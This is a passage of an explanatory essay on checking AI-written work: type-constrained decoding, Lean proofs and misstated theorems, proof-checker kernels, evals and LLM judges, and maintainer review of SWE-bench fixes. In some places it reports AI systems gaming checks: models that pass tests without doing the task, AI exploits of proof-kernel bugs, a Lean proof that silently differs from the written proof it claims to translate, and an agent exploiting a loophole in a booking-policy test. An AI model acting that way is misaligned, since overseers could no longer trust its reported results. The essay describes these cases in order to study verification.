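Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups set up their experiments. The type checker covers only part of TypeScript, and Mündler and colleagues wanted to estimate what a checker for the whole language would achieve. They therefore kept every unconstrained program that compiled and regenerated only the failures with constraints. A program that doesn't compile fails its tests anyway, so this procedure could raise the score but never lower it. It also gave the constrained method a second attempt, which the unconstrained method did not get. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the first token, so their results include the harm constraints did to programs that would have compiled without them.

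In one exercise that shows how the harm happens, the model had to count the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) up to a limit. Unconstrained, it wrote a main function that called `isPalindrome` and then defined `isPalindrome` underneath. TypeScript permits this common practice, but the type checker in the decoding software did not allow calls to functions that the model had yet to define. Once the model had written `is`, the software blocked `Palindrome`. The model had to choose an existing function whose name begins with "is", and it chose `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. It then wrote an unused helper function called `isN`, and the resulting program was well typed but wrong.

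Without constraints, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, of which the type checker would have rejected 982, or 23%. Biagiola and colleagues argue that these rejections force the model into text to which it assigns very low probability, where it writes poor code or repeats itself until it runs out of time. As evidence, they found that constrained programs were less probable on average under the model that wrote them, and that those that timed out were extremely improbable. On problems solved both with and without constraints, there was no difference in probability.

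The diagnosis fits the evidence but explains only part of the gap. Timeouts affected 3.5% of Qwen's constrained programs, and crashes in the checking software seem to account for about 3 more points. A better-built checker with the same incomplete coverage would have lost by a smaller margin.

A team can also train the model to stay within the part of the language that the checker supports. Biagiola and colleagues trained two models with a reward for programs that passed the type checker. Qwen's constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, which was still below the 82.0% it reached without constraints. The small model's unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. They attribute this drop to the reward, which favoured well-typed programs whether or not they worked.

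The alternative is to make the checker complete. Biagiola and colleagues could not do this for TypeScript, so they switched to TOML, a simple notation for configuration files, and enforced only its grammar. Enforcing the complete grammar raised the smallest model's share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen-2.5-32B gained one point, and the newer Qwen-3-Coder-Next, which almost never made grammar mistakes, gained nothing. When they changed one grammar rule to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen-3-Coder-Next fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time.

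That experiment involved no types. A token-by-token checker that is both sound and complete is unrealistic for a language as rich as TypeScript. Both groups also used short exercises, because the checker can't handle programs that define their own classes. The case for blocking type errors is therefore stronger for small models and simple languages than for the models that now write most commercial code.

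### Letting the model finish

The alternative is to let the model complete the program, compile it, and return any error messages for another attempt. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes this loop as simple but slow to give feedback, since a mistake in the first line is found only after the model has written the last. But the engineer can use the real compiler, which accepts the palindrome program at once. The loop also works with commercial models. Most providers return only the chosen tokens, so an outside engineer can't access the probabilities that constrained decoding would have to change.

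Mündler and colleagues tested one round of this loop on 292 HumanEval programs that did not compile, giving each model the program and the error message. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, produced a version that compiled in about a third of cases, and Qwen2.5-32B did so in 88%. But only 65% of Qwen's repaired programs passed their unit tests, and many of the others compiled but gave wrong answers. Applying constraints to the failed repairs raised the share of correct programs to 71%, though this again gave the model a second attempt.

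Compiler messages can help even more in languages with strict type systems. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested GPT-5 on Idris, a little-used language whose types can depend on values, such as the type of lists with exactly five items. Giving the model the compiler's messages helped more than natural-language prompting alone.

Newer systems try to give the model feedback sooner. *Trellis* (2026) adapts production compilers to check code while the model is still writing. When it finds an error, it rolls the program back to an earlier checkpoint and lets the model continue from there. The model gets early warnings, as in constrained decoding, from a compiler that supports the whole language.

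Type checking catches only the errors that the types rule out, however the engineer sets it up. A refund function that returns 0 for every customer can still compile. To reject it, the engineer needs types that can express what a refund should be.

### Proofs as typed programs

In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a mathematical statement is a type, and its proofs are the values of that type. To prove the statement, one writes an expression, called a term, of that type.

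Take the statement "if A and B are true, then B and A are true". A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of the whole statement is therefore a function that takes such a pair and returns a pair in the opposite order:

```
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line contains the statement, and the second contains the proof. If the author forgot to swap the pair and wrote `⟨a, b⟩` at the end, Lean would find a proof of A where the type requires a proof of B and reject the function, for the same reason a type checker rejects `refund("50.00", 12)`.

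Statements about programs work in the same way. Once an engineer has translated the refund function into Lean, the rule that no refund may exceed the price looks like this:

```
theorem never_too_much (paid days : Nat) :
    refund paid days ≤ paid
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero upwards. A proof of this theorem is a function that takes any price and any number of days and returns a proof that the refund for that pair is small enough. The proof covers every possible input, which Dijkstra thought no amount of testing could do. A function that always returns 0 also satisfies the rule, so the engineer would need further theorems to exclude it.

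Real proofs can run to millions of lines, and people and models usually write them with commands that construct the terms automatically. These tools don't need to be reliable, because every proof has to pass through the kernel, a small trusted program that checks the finished term against the statement, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The kernel plays the same role as the validator in Necula's proof-carrying code.

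This now works for software of practical size. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported in a March 2026 talk (de Moura 2026, *Lean*) that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. He said the Lean version passed the test suite and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

### Proving the wrong statement

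The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean checks the proof, but a person has to determine what the theorem means, which is easy to get wrong.

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the shop never pays out more than the customer paid, and expresses it as "the price minus the refund is never negative":

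```
theorem shop_never_loses (paid days : Nat) :
    0 ≤ paid - refund paid days := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this, and the proof after `:=` is a single library fact, that zero is less than or equal to every natural number. Natural numbers have no negative values, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. If the function refunded 10,000 cents on a purchase of 5,000, the difference would also be 0 and the theorem would still hold, as it does for every possible refund function. The earlier version, `refund paid days ≤ paid`, would be false for that function, although the two statements look equivalent when read as ordinary arithmetic.

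A misstatement can also make a theorem too strong. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup> is a counterexample. This mistake is less dangerous, because nobody can prove a false statement and the author will eventually ask why. If the statement is too weak, the author gets no such warning, and a model told to find a proof will find one quickly.

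For the refund rule, an expert could spot the problem in a minute. Statements in research mathematics are harder to check because they depend on the definitions of everything they mention. Xena Project describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that takes more than 10,000 lines on top of the standard library just to state. When the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. The author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The strongest evidence that the definitions were right was the proof itself. A proof would be no evidence of this for `shop_never_loses`, but it is decent evidence here because the theorem lists every finite simple group, so a botched definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the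 theorem false.

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted a larger sample on 6 October 2026, consisting of 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model that covered 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended.

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, as Xena Project notes. This is weak evidence for Lean, because the withdrawals reflect a single error, and a random error would more likely than not have occurred among the 55% of manuscripts without code. The better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean's kernel would not have accepted a proof that needed the wrong sign.

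Type checking, however, verifies only what the code states, which may not be the paper's main theorem. Of 290 results with Lean code, Xena Project found about 38 in which the code does not state that theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but readers who saw "comes with Lean code" could assume that it did. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute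 the conjecture but not to establish the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

Even when the main theorem matches, the written proof can differ from the one Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a faulty proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that the Lean proof had passed might have concluded that the written one was sound.

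Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they object to treating the code as a review of the paper. A mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives can't rely on the Lean code for it.

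The same caution applies when a model delivers a verified program with a description of what it does, because the kernel has checked the theorems but nobody has checked the description. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a small website's audit of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

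### Who checks the checker

A model could also get a false theorem accepted by attacking the checking process. An author can add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and use a bad one to prove almost anything. For any AI-written proof, the Xena Project therefore asks whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, which axioms the proof uses and whether a second kernel also accepts it. The Lean Language Reference divides proof attempts into "honest" ones, which may contain mistakes, and "malicious" ones, which are meant to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

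This classification is a precaution. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in it without being asked. But AI has become very good at finding such bugs, which can make Lean's kernel accept a proof of something false. During 2026, researchers found a burst of them in the kernel and in other proof checkers.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, on the theory that two independent programs are unlikely to share a bug, and by adding kernels that are themselves formally verified. In October 2026, Lean began to ship with con-leche, a kernel that Anthropic's Claude models wrote and verified under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that whenever con-leche accepts a set of definitions and theorems, they provably have a model in set theory, so they can't contradict one another. This rules out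 programming mistakes in the kernel that would let a contradiction through. Con-leche also executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. It was one of the tools people used to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

Some things still have to be taken on trust. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked it, which is slightly circular. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug could let a wrong proof pass both versions only if both compilers, or the software that runs with them, failed in compatible ways.

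Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the Xena Project post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines of code and took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile. Proof files can also become invalid over time. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files stopped compiling under a newer release of Lean, and eight theorems in the others began to list an extra axiom because the underlying library had changed, although the theorems' meaning had not.

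Con-leche and zlib suit this method because people can state what they want from them much more briefly than they can write the program. The kernel is complicated, but the requirement that it accept no contradictions is short. For a compression library, a central requirement is that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, which is hard to misstate. This requirement is incomplete, because a program that never made any file smaller would satisfy it, but an ordinary test would reveal that problem immediately.

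The shop's refund function lacks this advantage. A complete specification would have to contain the refund policy, including both deadlines and the rounding rule, and in Lean it would look almost the same as the function. An engineer who wrongly believed the first deadline excluded day 30 could write `days < 30` in both. The model would prove that they match, the kernel would accept the proof, and customers who returned a coat on day 30 would still get only half their money back.

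## Unit tests for model behaviour

Type checkers and proofs examine a finished piece of work. If the refund shop lets a model answer customers' emails, it also wants to know how the model will behave after someone edits the prompt or switches to a newer version. Engineers try to find out with evals, which are scored tests that many of them call unit tests for language models.

### Assertions on every change

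Husain (2024), in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, takes the comparison almost literally. As a consultant he worked on Lucy, an AI assistant that the company Rechat makes for estate agents. Lucy improved quickly at first and then stalled, because each fix to the prompt caused a new failure somewhere else. Husain's remedy is three levels of testing. The first and cheapest is assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of an output and fail the test if it isn't. Engineers can run these on every change. At the second level, people and models grade recorded conversations on a regular schedule. The third, used after major changes, is an A/B test, which gives two groups of real users different versions and compares what they do.

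Some of Lucy's assertions cover property searches. A user might ask for homes in San Jose with more than three bedrooms for under $2 million. Lucy turns the request into a database query, and the test checks that the query returns exactly one listing when only one matches, several when several match, and none when none do. Another assertion checks every reply for the long internal codes that identify database records, which Lucy is prompted not to reveal. Rechat runs hundreds of these tests with ordinary CI tools and adds new ones as users run into new failures.

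These are literally tests, but "unit" is a less accurate term. A unit test runs one part alone, while the property search runs the model, the query and the database together, which makes it an integration test. The model itself has no parts that an engineer could test separately, and this affects how failures are fixed. When the refund function fails its test for day 30, the engineer can correct the faulty line and leave the rest of the function as it was. When Lucy fails, the engineer has no such line to correct and has to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model. Either change can alter the answers to every other request, so the whole suite has to run again.

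The required pass rate differs too. Fowler would stop a build for one failing test, whereas Husain calls the pass rate "a product decision" that depends on which failures a company will tolerate. *AI Evals*, a guide he wrote with the computer scientist Shreya Shankar, warns that a team with a 100% pass rate is probably not testing hard enough and that 70% might be more informative. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* resolves most of this conflict by distinguishing regression evals from capability evals. Regression evals, which serve the same purpose as the tests in Fowler's rule, check that an agent can still do what it used to do, and should pass nearly every time. Capability evals contain tasks that the agent struggles with, so they should start with a low pass rate. Once the agent has mastered those tasks, the team moves them to the regression suite.

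A single pass rate counts all failures equally. If the shop's model passes 190 of 200 tests, the other ten could be slightly stiff apologies or refunds to the wrong card. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, would set a separate pass threshold for each requirement. When the same test runs several times, one reply in the wrong data format should fail it, while a politeness test could pass if most replies are polite.

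### Earlier tests of trained models

Breck, Cai and colleagues published *The ML Test Score* in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. It lists 28 tests for machine-learning systems at Google, each written as an assertion. The researchers needed a new list because a trained model's behaviour is hard to specify in advance. They compared training to compilation, with the training data as part of the source code, and concluded that the data need tests too. For example, a schema might state that an adult is between one and ten feet tall. Before release, a model might have to keep its error below 5% on each important group of cases and within 1% of the previous version's. In a survey of several dozen Google teams, no test on the list was used by more than 80% of teams.

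Most of those tests concern the data and the machinery around the model. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned to behaviour with a method called CheckList. Since a language model has no separate components, they tested capabilities instead, such as coping with negation or with names. CheckList has three kinds of test. Here is one of each, with the results for a Google product that labelled text as positive, negative or neutral in late 2019:

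| Kind of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases with known answers | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Replace one place name with another in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation: a change that should move the result one way | Add "You are lame" to a tweet, which must not make it more positive | 34.6% |

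These rates provide little evidence about current models, but they are good evidence for the method because models for this task looked about as accurate as people on standard benchmarks. A team with an extensively tested commercial product also found new bugs with CheckList. In another study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

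Only the minimum functionality test needs somebody to supply the right answer. Invariance and directional expectation tests compare one output with another, which proved useful once models began to write whole paragraphs.

### When many answers are right

The oracle for a function that sorts numbers is trivial. Given 3, 1, 2, the function must return 1, 2, 3, and any other output is wrong. A summary or a piece of advice has many acceptable versions, and sensible readers may disagree about which versions are acceptable. Such an output can also fail in several ways at once. Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* that a reply to a customer can be rude but valid or polite but wrong, and that both count as incorrect.

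Suppose a customer writes to the refund shop about a 50-dollar coat. She bought it 45 days ago for her father's funeral, it tore during the service, and she wants her money back. The model replies:

> I'm so sorry to hear about your coat. As you bought it 45 days ago, we can refund half the price, so you'll get 25 dollars back on your card within five days. In the meantime, why not treat yourself to something from our new party range?

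A rule can check that the reply states the amount the refund function returns, reveals no internal record codes, and stays under 100 words. This reply meets all three requirements.

Other requirements need judgement. The apology should sound sincere, the explanation should be clear, and the reply should address her request. Most readers would probably agree that the first two sentences meet these requirements, though some would find "so sorry to hear about your coat" a little glib.

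Some requirements were never written down. No one at the shop thought to forbid advertising party clothes to a customer in mourning, but everyone would object to it. Whoever wrote the shop's policy was thinking only of customers who change their minds, and did not mention coats that fall apart. One employee might say that a torn coat deserves a full refund at any time, and another that the 60-day rule applies to everything. Until they settle this, even the rule that checks the refund amount may use the wrong number.

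Anthropic gives a similar example, in which several kinds of check test an agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 dollars and closed the ticket within ten turns. A model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the actual policy. Together, these checks cover both fixed rules and matters of judgement, but only for problems that someone has anticipated.

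### Substitutes for an expected answer

When engineers can't write down the right output, one alternative is to test for a property that every correct output must have. In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs and checks whether each output has the property. For sorting, two properties are enough: the output is in ascending order, and it contains the same numbers as the input. Without the second property, a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

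Any list of properties for the shop's replies is incomplete in that way. "You get 25 dollars. Stop complaining." would satisfy every rule above. Adding more rules can cause the opposite mistake, which is rejecting good replies. One automatic tool used a function meant to keep criticism out of product descriptions by searching for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". If the shop used that function, it would reject "I understand why you're disappointed", which is fine in a reply to a complaint.

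A metamorphic test checks a relation between two outputs. If *P*(*x*) is the model's output for input *x*, *f* is a change to the input, and *g* is the change that should follow in the output, then the test requires

*P*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*P*(*x*))

A shop testing a model that decides refunds could change the customer's name and require the same refund, or move the purchase from 45 days ago to 75 and require a refund of zero. CheckList's invariance and directional tests work like this. Nobody has to know the right answer to the original request, so one rule can produce thousands of tests. But a model that is consistently wrong will pass many of them. For example, a model that refused every refund would pass both of the shop's tests.

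The other typical failure is a bad metamorphic relation. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul et al., 2025) applied metamorphic tests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. Given background facts but no worked examples, Gemini answered 94% of the original questions correctly, but its answers satisfied the relation for negation in only 64% of cases. Some of the failures in the paper are plainly the model's fault. For example, Gemini said that a US military academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, then changed its answer when two letters in "sclerosis" were swapped.

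Other failures may be the fault of the test. One example of negation turns "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" into "would it be not uncommon", and the relation requires the opposite answer, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. In another pair, GPT-4o said that a Californian county requires airplanes to be quiet but not that it requires them to be silent. The relation counts this as an error because it treats the two words as synonyms, but no county could require airplanes to be silent. A relation is a claim about language and needs checking just as an expected answer does.

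For requirements such as tone, engineers increasingly use a model as the judge. They give it the output and a list of criteria (a rubric), and it returns a verdict. This is inexpensive and works however the output is worded. The drawback, according to *SCALES* (2026), is that a test of whether a summary is coherent usually needs a language model too, so the test has the same unpredictability it is supposed to detect.

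A judge can also ignore its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with grading criteria, and reversed the meaning of the criteria while leaving the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in the pairs with the open model Gemma and 32.2% in those with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked a selection by hand. A great many would have to be faulty to explain a gap this large. More likely, the judge mostly recorded whether an answer looked good in general. Stronger judges may do better, but a team can run the same experiment on its own judge in an afternoon.

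Adding a second judge is weak protection. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that both judges may favour fluent answers over accurate ones, in which case they will agree on the wrong scores. Judges also change over time, and *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses how to tell whether a falling score comes from the product or from the judge. In one of its experiments, the only change was a stricter judge prompt, with an instruction to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. A team that saw only the scores might spend a week repairing a model that had not changed.

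The usual remedy is to compare the judge's verdicts with a person's. Husain sent a colleague a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 outputs every few days, compared the colleague's verdicts with the judge's, and revised the judge's prompt until the two mostly matched. He cautions that simple agreement misleads when failures are rare. If 5 of 100 replies are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with the person 95% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. Teams should therefore measure separately how many bad replies the judge catches and how many of the replies it flags are actually bad. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 examples with human verdicts for each type of failure, so a judge takes much more work than an assertion.

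### What a verdict rests on

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as the oracle for a test of software. They sorted the oracles by source of authority, meaning what a person could point to when defending a pass or a fail. The refund examples in this table are new, but the categories and counts are theirs:

| Source of authority | Example | Studies |
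|---|---|---|
| A written description of the intended behaviour | The refund policy | 35 |
| The current code or its existing tests | What the refund function returns today | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | A model's idea of a fair refund | 17 |
| Criteria that a person supplies for the occasion | The manager's view of this case | 7 |
| A separate program for the same job | Another shop's refund calculator | 5 |
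| An earlier version | Last month's refund function | 2 |
| Obvious failure | The program crashes | 0 |

In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle needed no specification. Such oracles can be used on ordinary software, which seldom has a specification, but when someone disputes a verdict, there is little to check it against. An oracle that treats the current code as correct will also accept any bug already in that code.

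The review excludes studies that test the language model itself, so its counts do not describe evals, but its main distinction, between how a verdict is produced and why anyone should believe it, still applies. The term "LLM as a judge" describes only how the verdict is produced. Of the 22 studies that used a model as a judge, nine relied mainly on the model's own knowledge and eight on a written specification. In the shop, a judge that compares the reply with the refund policy and a judge that decides whether the reply is "good" may run on the same model and return the same verdict. If a customer complains, the manager can defend only the first judge's verdict by showing the customer the policy.

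Mughal and Bilal also found that 38 studies reported oracles too weak to catch the faults they should, while only 11 reported oracles so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. These figures count reports, and overly strict oracles may attract less attention. Only 13 studies tested for weakness directly by planting faults to see whether the oracle caught them, as Fowler's imp would. The shop could test its judge this way by inserting the party range into otherwise fine replies.

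### Graders who revise their criteria

Every substitute ultimately depends on people, who write the properties and relations and supply the verdicts that a judge has to match. Anthropic calls human graders the gold standard, while noting that they are slow and expensive. For the comparison with unit tests to hold, they must also know what they want before they see the output.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which nine practitioners with experience building on language models tried EvalGen, a tool for creating evals. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as instructions for a judge. It then asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad and keeps the checks that best match those marks. In the study, the prompt asked a model to extract up to three well-known names from each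 of 100 tweets and describe them, but not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they had not foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had begun by rejecting any reply that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how many replies failed, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this process criteria drift, in which people discover the criteria they need for grading outputs by grading them.

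The rule about hashtags was clearly worded but could be read in two ways. If a tweet contained #Nike, one participant wanted Nike left out, while another wanted it included without the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the # character and matched only the second participant's grades. Further grading could not have helped the first participant, because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading. A third participant, who was unsure which reading was right, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

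The grades also had problems. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. Several admitted that a program could judge some things, such as word count, better than they could. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

Criteria drift covers two kinds of change that a shop should keep separate. The hashtag question, like the question of whether the refund period runs from purchase or delivery, arose because an example exposed a gap in the specification. When participants relaxed "all" to "most", however, the original criterion was clear, and they changed it because the model kept failing. That may have been sensible if the original was needlessly strict, but relaxing criteria for this reason can also lower a standard that should have been kept.

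Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because the participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to the way courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. The study can't show whether they are right, because its nine participants, all experts, spent at most 40 minutes on a task they hadn't chosen, and no customers depended on the results. People who have handled refunds for ten years presumably start with firmer criteria, but they would still have no rule about party clothes.

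Later researchers have mostly put the finding to use. *RubricCraft* (2026) treats EvalGen as its closest precedent, and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a tool that derives scoring rules from examples instead of asking for them at the start. The latter paper also describes a difficulty absent from the original study. Scoring criteria must combine into rules that cover every input, which gets harder as the inputs become more varied. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, gives some idea of how common the problem is outside the laboratory. Twelve participants said they began with informal "vibe checks", and practitioners described the standard metrics they had tried as often "bordering on useless".

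### Writing the test first

In *Q: Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) generally advise against writing evals before the features they check, the order Fowler uses for tests. A language model can fail in so many ways that nobody can predict which ones will matter, so they advise teams to read real outputs first and write evals for the errors they find. They make an exception for known constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor. *AI Evals* adds that writing a rubric too early can do harm, because reviewers concentrate on its items and overlook everything else. In its example, an agent passes refund requests to a person, as the policy requires, but reviewers may not realise how frustrating the process is for customers unless they read a few of the conversations.

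The opposing view also has support. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) proposes that teams agree on acceptance tests before development and turn unacceptable harms into release gates. It describes an experiment to compare this with writing the prompt first, but the experiment has not been run. Anthropic also wants teams to define success early, because two engineers can read the same specification and interpret the edge cases differently. It considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. By that standard, the torn coat is a bad task until the shop decides what it owes for faulty goods, and writing the test would at least force that decision.

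In practice the two camps are closer than they sound. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and Husain and Shankar accept early tests for firm rules. In the case of the coat complaint, the shop can write the test for the refund amount before seeing any replies, because the policy sets the amount. It will write a better test for tone after somebody has read a few dozen replies. It will probably add the ban on advertising to the bereaved only after such an email has caused embarrassment. Once all three tests exist, the shop can use them to check the next version of the model, so for that version they were all written in advance.

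Tests written in advance can also reject good work that their writers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and argues that this solution was better for the user. The airline might well prefer to count it as a failure. More examples would not settle that disagreement, since it is about whose interests the agent should serve.

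Criteria drift also complicates the independence assumption, under which the author must not adapt to the check, because here the check adapts to the author. Necula's receiver publishes its safety policy before any program arrives, so a bad program can't influence the policy. But a reviewer who has read 500 curt replies from the model may come to see them as normal and write a rubric that passes them. Reading outputs is still the best way to find requirements nobody wrote down, so the shop can't simply forbid it. It can write down its firm requirements before anyone starts reading, and treat any later relaxation as a policy change that needs a reason and a manager's approval. New requirements found through reading can go straight into the suite.

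## Passing tests as grounds for accepting AI-written code

Code is easier to test than emails because once the shop has settled its policy, the refund function has one right answer for every price and day. Suppose an AI agent rewrites the function and every test passes. The shop must decide whether to use the new version without anybody reading it. Some models learn to pass tests without doing the task, but a passing suite can mislead even when a model hasn't done this. How much a pass shows depends on what the tests leave out and who wrote them.

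### The case for relying on tests

There is a good case for accepting the new function. A test suite runs in minutes, costs almost nothing and, flaky tests aside, gives the same result whoever wrote the code. Human reviewers are less impartial. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed CI. For every kind of change, respondents who rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one outnumbered those who rated it higher. The difference was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher.

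Experience at one company suggests that this caution may be excessive. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. (A pull request is a proposed change that goes through checks and approval before it joins the shared code.) The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and there was no sign that AI-written changes led to a burst of bug fixes in the following two weeks.

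He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't support much more than that. Developers often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and faults that nobody notices don't appear in the figures. The company also had safeguards besides tests, since people and AI tools each reviewed most pull requests.

### What maintainers reject

A March 2026 study by the evaluation group METR looked more closely at individual changes, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of the fault and the code from before a person fixed it, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests. To pass, the model's fix must satisfy the tests that came with the human fix and break none of the older ones.

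METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects, to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a project. Of the changes they reviewed, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers can be wrong too, or simply strict, so METR needed to know how often they would reject acceptable work. It also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had actually merged, without saying who had written what. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for each model by that figure:

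adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Across all the problems, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

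The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke other code. In both cases, the tests had missed a fault. Other changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and the tests did not measure those qualities. For example, an agent at the refund shop might copy the 30-day and 60-day deadlines into the website and the email program as well as the refund function. Every test would pass, but if the shop later extended the 30-day deadline to 45 days, an engineer would have to find and change all three copies.

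The figure of one half is not a good estimate for current models, because the agents in the study date from mid-2024 to September 2025 and METR notes that newer ones might do better. The agents also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the change. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The review conditions were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers could not run the usual CI checks, though METR told them that the changes had passed tests, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. But METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

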